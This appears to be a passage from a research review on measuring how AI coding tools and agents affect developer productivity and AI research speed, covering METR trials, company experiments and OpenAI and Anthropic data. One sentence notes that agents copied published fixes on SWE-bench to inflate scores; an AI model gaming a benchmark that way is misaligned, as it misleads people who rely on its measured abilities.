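METR's main concern was selection bias, which arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from the ones it is supposed to represent. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

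Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. With AI the ten tasks take eight hours instead of ten, a saving of 20%. Now suppose the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up. The eight tasks left in the trial take seven hours with AI instead of eight, so the trial measures a saving of only 12.5%.

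The coin flip cannot correct this error. It allows a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit, but provides no information about the ones they keep back. A trial with thousands of developers who all behaved this way would still estimate 12.5%, only more precisely.

Some developers also abandoned tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the ones they finished would make working without it look faster than it was. METR thinks the lower pay made these problems worse, because developers had less reason to put up with working without AI.

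Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer might start an agent on one task, work on another while waiting, and then have to decide how many minutes to report for each. Some developers said the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI, so work done with AI was not always comparable to work done without it.

METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. Selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for judging what the newest tools can do.

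### An independent reanalysis

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD used METR's published data to look for differences in AI's effect between tasks and between developers. TFD estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% across the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, 5% for other tasks, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most.

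These differences are consistent with METR's explanation. If AI helps more on the tasks where developers expect it to, withholding those tasks lowers the measured benefit. But the evidence is weak, because TFD did not calculate the uncertainty and chose the one-hour threshold partly for the large difference it produced.

TFD also tried to estimate how much selection could matter, by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them more than the rest. The result was a saving of about 20%. TFD chose its assumptions to favour a large effect and heavily weighted the single developer with the highest estimate, so the figure illustrates what selection could do.

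Even so, it may not be an upper limit, because the missing tasks could be unlike any in the data, and a single one can outweigh all the others. In the earlier example, AI shortens eight tasks from eight hours in total to seven. Adding one withheld task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two would make the total fall from 28 hours to nine, a saving of 68%.

However, a saving that large may not be real if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on the task. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) distinguish between the time AI saves on tasks people would have done anyway, the time it saves on tasks they choose once they have AI, and the increase in the value of their work. They call tasks "Cadillac tasks" when AI saves far more time than the result is worth. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in one hour instead of ten, but would have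 drawn a simple chart in 20 minutes without AI. The nine hours saved are a poor measure of how much more useful work the researcher has done.

### Estimates from agent transcripts

Coding agents keep transcripts of what the user typed and what the agent did. Amy Deng's study for METR (2026) tested whether these transcripts could replace expensive trials, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven members of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. Nobody had to work without AI, so the staff had no reason to withhold tasks.

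To estimate the time without AI, Deng used GPT-5 to judge from a shortened version of each transcript how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. Deng told it to ignore failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. To estimate the time with AI, Deng counted the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message. Somebody who typed messages in 12 periods would be counted as working for two hours. If GPT-5 estimated that the results would have taken eight hours without AI, the time saving would be fourfold.

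The estimated time savings for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Deng considers these estimates a soft upper bound and thinks the real productivity gain was much lower, partly because the transcripts leave out work done without Claude Code. A person who works four times as fast during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

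The transcripts also include many tasks that people would not otherwise have done. Deng had one person review eight pull requests, and about half of the estimated work in them was of this kind.

GPT-5's judgments are another source of error. Deng compared them with 34 estimates by METR staff and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, but usually too high. When several staff members estimated their own savings over a few days, all gave lower figures than those derived from the transcripts. The measure of time with AI is also rough, since it counts one short message as ten minutes and leaves out half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing.

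The person with the highest estimate usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly used one. Deng suspects that running agents in parallel can save a lot of time, which METR's trials could miss because they measured one task at a time. But there were only seven people, and this person may just have had more work that suited agents.

The transcripts are biased in the opposite direction from the second trial, because they contain mainly work that people chose to do with AI, and the trial was missing much of that kind of work. But the two sets of results do not give a range for the true effect, because METR's staff and the open-source developers were doing different jobs.

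### A trial that compares two models

To improve its trials, METR has considered paying people more for shorter experiments, or having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. The second option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR has also considered giving everyone the same task, so that nobody could withhold tasks where AI helps most.

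METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this last approach. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes, or further trains, an AI model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

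Because everyone had AI, METR did not have to find people willing to work without it. But the pilot does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The speedup from Fable 5 over no AI would be about 2.7 times if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, but 1.8 times if Opus 4.6 made no difference. The task was also an optimisation problem with an easily measured result, and METR had already seen agents improve quickly on that kind of work. METR has not yet found a reliable way to measure how much the tools of late 2026 help experienced developers with ordinary work on their own projects.

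## Company experiments and records of software output

Companies have given AI coding tools to thousands of their own programmers, and most of the larger studies find that people with the tools submit more code. The increase in software that reaches users is much smaller. In records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%.

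### The early trials

GitHub launched Copilot in 2022 as an autocomplete tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. Just before the launch, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested it on 95 freelance programmers, giving Copilot to a randomly chosen group. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed 12 tests, and those who finished sooner earned more, up to $160. In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

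*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls this the most repeated productivity figure in the sources it covers. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), for example, builds on it to argue that Copilot's benefit is large and grows over time. Peng and colleagues were more careful, noting that their task did not involve working with other people on a large project and that they had not measured code quality.

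*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed later experiments that covered the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. According to the MIT Sloan School of Management, the companies designed and ran the experiments. Two of the paper's six authors worked for Microsoft, and an MIT programme funded two of the others. Each company gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group of developers before the rest, and the researchers counted pull requests.

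Many developers ignored the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference in output between the groups to estimate the effect on people who used the tool. For example, if half of the developers offered a tool use it and the whole group's output rises by 13%, the users' output must have risen by an average of 26%, assuming the offer itself had no effect.

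By this calculation, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had also abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The data from that experiment suggest a fall in pull requests, with a very wide margin of error, and including the data lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

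Google ran its own trial in the summer of 2024, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 96 Google engineers the same task, adding a service for recording messages to ten files of unfamiliar code. The half who could use three AI features in Google's code editor took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 minutes for the others. After adjusting for seniority and coding habits, the researchers estimated that the AI features reduced the time by 21%, but the confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. All the researchers worked for Google and were testing the company's own tools.

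The results are easier to compare as the amount of work done in a given time, relative to working without AI.

| Trial | Work | Output with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A small new program | 2.26 times | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | 1.26 times | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| Paradis and colleagues | A set task in unfamiliar company code | 1.27 times | 0.97 to 1.67 |

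### Why the early results differ

The freelancers' task suited Copilot unusually well because a simple web server is a common exercise and didn't have to fit into an existing program. *Dear Diary* (2024) reports an average gain of 42% in a Copilot trial at ANZ Bank that also used set tasks. Google's engineers had a set task too, but they had to search the company's code, follow its conventions and update its tests, so autocomplete could speed up less of the work.

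Timing a task can show a gain that does not appear in a count of pull requests. For example, a developer who finishes a task an hour sooner may spend that hour in a meeting instead of writing more code.

Experience may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more in the freelance trial and at Microsoft. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, involved experts working on large programs they already knew well.

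### Coding agents at Microsoft

These trials tested tools that suggest or edit pieces of code, not coding agents. Randomized evidence on agents is scarce, partly because many developers now refuse to work without AI, as METR found. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a trial in which only 20 people solved tasks with both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, in random order. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett, 2026) describes a registered experiment in which the models will also attempt every task alone. The results could show how well a model's unaided score predicts its value to a programmer.

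Most of the evidence on agents comes from studies that compare people before and after they start using one. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It estimated how many pull requests engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 would have merged without it. The estimate used the output of colleagues who never tried the agents, and 15 months of earlier records showing how the two groups' output moved together.

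Over the next 115 days, the early users merged 24% more pull requests than estimated, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so this is an additional gain from the agents. The researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected. That check cannot rule out a change that began in January for another reason. For example, engineers might have tried an agent because they were about to start work that suited it.

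Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on at least five days. The agent may not have caused all of this difference, because an engineer who spends a week writing code rather than in meetings will both use an agent more and merge more pull requests.

Copilot CLI users gained 25% and Claude Code users 11%. This is weak evidence that Copilot CLI is better, because Microsoft gave Claude Code mainly to particular divisions, and engineers chose whether to use an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

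Earlier research found that the gains from Cursor in open-source projects disappeared within three months. At Microsoft the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference within the margin of error. The Microsoft gain therefore lasted longer than Cursor's, but four months of data is too little to tell whether it will continue.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use Cursor and Claude Code without spending limits. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, so the study is more independent than most.

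Developers produced an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it. They then subtracted the change in output over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. If the target led everyone to submit 10% more pull requests, for example, the subtraction would remove that increase.

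A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the gain had reached 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Output also rose across the whole company for another reason, which may have been AI that reached everybody at once, such as automated reviewers, or something unrelated to AI. Because the cause is unclear, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09 in total. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two other statistical methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.

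Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, although a target based on pull requests gives them a reason to. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked only about one extra day a month. New features doubled, while bug fixes rose 2.6-fold. The larger rise in bug fixes could mean that developers were clearing old faults or that AI was creating new ones, but the records do not show which.

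In projects started since 2022, developers produced 44% more pull requests after adopting AI. The increase in older projects was 12%, which could have been due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI was least helpful to experts in large, mature projects, but the company's newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference.

Average spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

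### Who reviews the extra code?

The company's total pull requests tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to handle. Much of the reviewing shifted to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on 39% of pull requests before the target and 21% by the end.

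Code quality did not fall suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These are rough measures, because a fault can stay hidden for months and developers rarely undo a change just because it is hard to maintain.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. Public data are less clear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests on GitHub receive less review and merge several times faster than people's, but that both trends can reverse when the data are analyzed in other, equally reasonable ways.

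### More complicated code

Open-source projects provide better evidence about the code itself, because researchers can analyse it directly. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) tracks projects before and after they adopted coding agents, and compares them with similar projects that did not adopt them. One measure is cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. The score rises when a program has many conditions nested inside one another.

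| Change after adopting agents | No AI editor before | AI editor before |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% more | 3% more (not significant) |
| Lines added | 77% more | 6% fewer (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | 35% higher | 43% higher |

When projects that already used an AI editor adopted agents, their code became more complicated without a measurable increase in output. The analysis adjusts for the size of each project, so growth alone should not explain the added complexity. Agents may write needlessly complicated code, or they may let developers attempt more complicated features.

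How a project uses agents may affect how much complexity rises. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects by how developed their AI practices were, such as keeping written instructions for agents alongside the code. Complexity rose by 53% in the least developed group and 27% in the others, and warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 24% and 14% respectively. Output rose by about the same amount in each group. The written instructions may have helped, but teams that write them are probably more careful in other ways too.

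Complexity matters mainly because it can make code harder to change later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that agents improve programmers' productivity but harm their understanding, which could also make later changes harder. But He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which programmers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. The evidence that agents make code more complex is therefore stronger than the evidence that the added complexity slows later work.

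### From lines of code to finished releases

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys organisations about how quickly they deliver software and how often their releases cause problems. *Vibe Coding* reports that in the 2024 survey, delivery speed and stability were both getting worse, even though most developers expected AI to make them more productive. The decline is consistent with the idea that faster coding can overload later stages of the work. But a survey cannot show that AI caused it, since companies that adopt AI quickly may also differ from others in how fast they grow or how often they change their products.

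DORA put AI adoption at 90% by 2025, according to He and colleagues, so developers who do not use AI are becoming hard to find. Coding agents have also spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them, and *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found them in almost all the new projects it sampled.

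In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They found that the effects of using autocomplete and agents together shrink at each successive stage of making software.

| Stage | Output after adopting the tools |
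|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People may try a new tool when they are about to write a lot of code, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two coding products without AI. They found very small effects, so this timing probably explains little of the increase.

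The averages still exaggerate the effect on busy professionals. They give the same weight to somebody who goes from one commit a week to two as to somebody who goes from 50 to 100. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, but by 62% among the most active. The figures for releases also come from a much smaller group, because they include only people who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool. The smaller effect on releases may therefore partly reflect differences between developers.

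The study also gives some evidence that better models raise output. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits shrank and then levelled off under two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. At their own company, however, He and colleagues found that AI users did not gain more than non-users after any of three model releases. This comparison could easily have missed an improvement, because few non-users remained by then and new models may have helped both groups through automated review.

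### Why faster coding need not mean faster delivery

Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours, with three spent writing the code and seven spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the coding takes one hour and the whole change takes eight, which is 1.25 times as fast. If coding took no time, the change would still take seven hours, which is about 1.43 times as fast.

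In general, if coding is a share f of the work and becomes s times as fast, the speedup for the whole job is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component can speed up a whole machine. The overall speedup can be smaller if faster coding adds work elsewhere. An extra hour spent reviewing the AI's code would raise the total in the example to nine hours and reduce the speedup to 1.11.

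Demirer and colleagues use a more elaborate model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as review. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the new effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage produces 1% more. The value of ρ depends on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of review. The researchers' estimates imply a ρ of −3, which means that extra code can make up for the shortage only to a small extent.

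If θ is 0.3, three times as much code raises output at the next stage by 12%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 13%. These gains are smaller than those in the ten-hour example because the model holds review effort fixed, while programmers in that example can spend the hours they save on review and other work. Demirer and colleagues chose the value of ρ to match the decline they had observed, so that value is not independent evidence that human work is the bottleneck.

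### What the calculation leaves out

The ten-hour example assumes that a person does one thing at a time. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' survey, an experienced Microsoft engineer said that an agent often needed several rounds of instructions, each taking 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer used that time to review other people's work or attend meetings. A slow agent can therefore still save a programmer a lot of time, and a programmer who runs several agents can have several changes under way at once.

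Parallel agents do not remove the limit by themselves. At best, they reduce the time a person spends on coding to zero, and the figure of 1.43 is already calculated on that basis. They can help further if the other seven hours include waiting, such as for a long set of tests to finish, because the programmer can direct another agent during that time. But if all seven hours require the programmer's attention, more agents only add to the work waiting for the programmer.

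AI can also help with the rest of the work. If it made coding three times as fast and everything else 1.5 times as fast, the ten-hour job would take about 5.7 hours, a speedup of 1.76. The company that He and colleagues studied was already using AI for much of its code review. Its developers' pull requests increased by more than the 1.43-fold limit in the example, so either coding was more than 30% of their work or other parts of it became faster too. Developers may have saved some of the time by checking code less carefully, which a count of pull requests would not show.

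Another objection is that measuring time saved on existing tasks leaves out software that nobody would otherwise have written. One Microsoft engineer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, something the engineer would never have tried before. He et al. found the largest increase in pull requests, 86%, among managers, probably because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. As with "Cadillac tasks", the value of such work depends on how useful the result is, not on the hours saved.

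Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of this value in four app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, had risen more slowly on Google Play, and had changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, which the researchers estimated from ratings or downloads, had not increased on any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users.

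The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be worth its cost even if only one employee uses it.

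## OpenAI and Anthropic: whether coding agents speed up AI research

AI companies build their models by writing software and running experiments. If coding agents speed up that work, coding ability is a measure of AI progress and also a cause of it, including progress in skills other than coding. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, but Anthropic has kept most of the evidence secret. At OpenAI, agents work far more hours than the researchers do, but without help they complete only about a third of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

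### Agent time, code, experiments and better models

People often mix up four quantities when they claim that AI research is getting faster: how long agents run, how much code researchers produce, how many experiments they run, and how fast the models improve. Running time, code and experiments can all grow much faster than the models improve.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June they had worked less than the people did. The figure counts all the hours agents work, including those spent on failed attempts, so it does not mean that OpenAI had in effect quadrupled its research staff. An agent that watches a training run for 24 hours adds three workdays to the total, although a person might have done the job by checking a screen ten times.

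Other measures of use have grown even faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use was worth just over $600 in mid-August. By October it was worth $2,400, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that spending can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or the models and scaffolds behave differently.

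Code output is closer to research but still hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the rise in Anthropic's code output implies about its researchers' speed. By Amdahl's law, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, even instant coding could at most double the number of finished projects, and therefore the amount of code needed for them. A larger increase in code would mean either that AI had also sped up the other work or that researchers were writing code they once would not have thought worth the effort. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions behind the analysis.

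The average number of experiments for each OpenAI researcher who ran experiments also rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Agents may have helped, but OpenAI also had much more computing power. More experiments bring faster progress only if researchers choose useful ones and learn from the results.

Some of the most convincing evidence that coding agents help OpenAI's researchers is that they now ask colleagues for technical help less often. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents therefore seem to have removed one source of delay, although this does not show how much faster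 the models improved.

### How OpenAI estimates whether agents succeed

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' requests to coding agents as successes or failures. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person, and left out any whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But researchers stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

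OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. Its main figures, which EconoTimes reports, count only tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated time for a person | Unaided success in March 2026 | Unaided success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unaided success is a strict standard. If agents complete 70 out of 100 tasks, but a researcher has to correct the agent in 35 of those 70, the unaided success rate is 35%. The researcher still gets 70 finished tasks, perhaps after spending a few minutes on each correction.

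The classifier could also be wrong. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety used on freelance projects accepted two to three times as many as people did. OpenAI's tasks may be easier to judge, since it is easy to check whether a repaired program runs. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the classifications more accurate, but it also removes much of the open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction, whose value may not be clear for months.

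### How delegation changes the success rate

Agents are much better at some research tasks than others. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and deliver their answers to users (inference and serving). According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

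Such a change can move the overall success rate even if the models stay the same. If 30% of the tasks are monitoring and 70% are inference code, the rates above give an overall success rate of 41%. If monitoring rises to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 57%. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI found that monitoring grew notably as a use of agents between January and August.

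Growing trust in agents could have the opposite effect, because it may lead researchers to give them harder tasks. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI also updated its method for the November comparison. The doubling on two-to-four-hour tasks is therefore good evidence that researchers were getting more finished work from agents, but weaker evidence of how much the models had improved.

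People still make most of the decisions about what to research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in OpenAI's September data. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure directly how fast models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

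Anthropic gave METR data on its training methods, use of computing power, staffing and internal models' benchmark scores, along with forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

The main public evidence is a trend in the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). After considering all the evidence, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

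The result depends on which models METR includes. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos could explain the data about as well as a lasting increase in pace. A single jump would be weak evidence of how fast the next models will improve.

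When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Estimates across all the alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that its pace doubled.

METR's conclusion also applies only to well-specified tasks. Some news coverage left this out. For example, the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Benchmark scores can rise faster than useful ability, as they did when agents copied published fixes on SWE-bench. The acceleration in research that needs judgment could therefore be smaller than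 the twofold acceleration measured on the AECI.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would therefore have risen by only about 20% without AI.

Companies can also improve models faster by training them with more computing power, but Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025. It could not test its estimate with a randomized trial because there is no version of Anthropic without coding agents to compare with. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) emphasises that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

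Such evidence may exist in the redacted parts. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. The redactions cover METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit and its analysis of what might slow progress.

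The hidden evidence may not settle the question either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

METR's judgment is worth taking seriously partly because METR is willing to contradict Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a larger speedup plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low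 risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The result also surprised people who had followed the question closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

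If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

Models improve both because researchers find better methods and because companies use more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, making two in total. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers have to find them three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, researchers would have to find them 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

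The second step is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as well as time to think of them. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour and doubling it requires four times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas first, and each later improvement takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report that their own speedup is about 12 times.

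The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. With a labour exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold increase needs only 4.8 times as much labour. The staff's estimates add little support, because METR's trials and surveys found that technical workers often overestimate how much AI helps them.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller benefit. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. A team of six with agents would then be about as valuable as a team of ten without them, so agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If agents made people ten times as productive, the researchers should be willing to lose up to 90% of the team. But the question was hypothetical, people may not want to give up colleagues, and they may have assumed they would still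 have weaker agents. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's.

### Naam's comparison with time horizons

Naam argues that agents are far less capable than forecasts based on METR's time horizon suggest, citing internal company data from OpenAI's November report and Google's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate the time horizons METR would measure for the same models, Naam converts their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

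Naam also reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. According to Naam, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

OpenAI's published success rates roughly support the 12-minute figure. METR's formula can convert those rates into horizons if the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one.

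| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are crude, because each pair comes from only two success rates and the 80% figures are for tasks much shorter than those in either group. But they show how much the choice of success rate matters. The 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam says, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. At 50% success, METR's figure of up to 27 hours for public models is about 12 times OpenAI's internal horizon, a large gap but far smaller than 133-fold.

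### Why the internal horizons are so short

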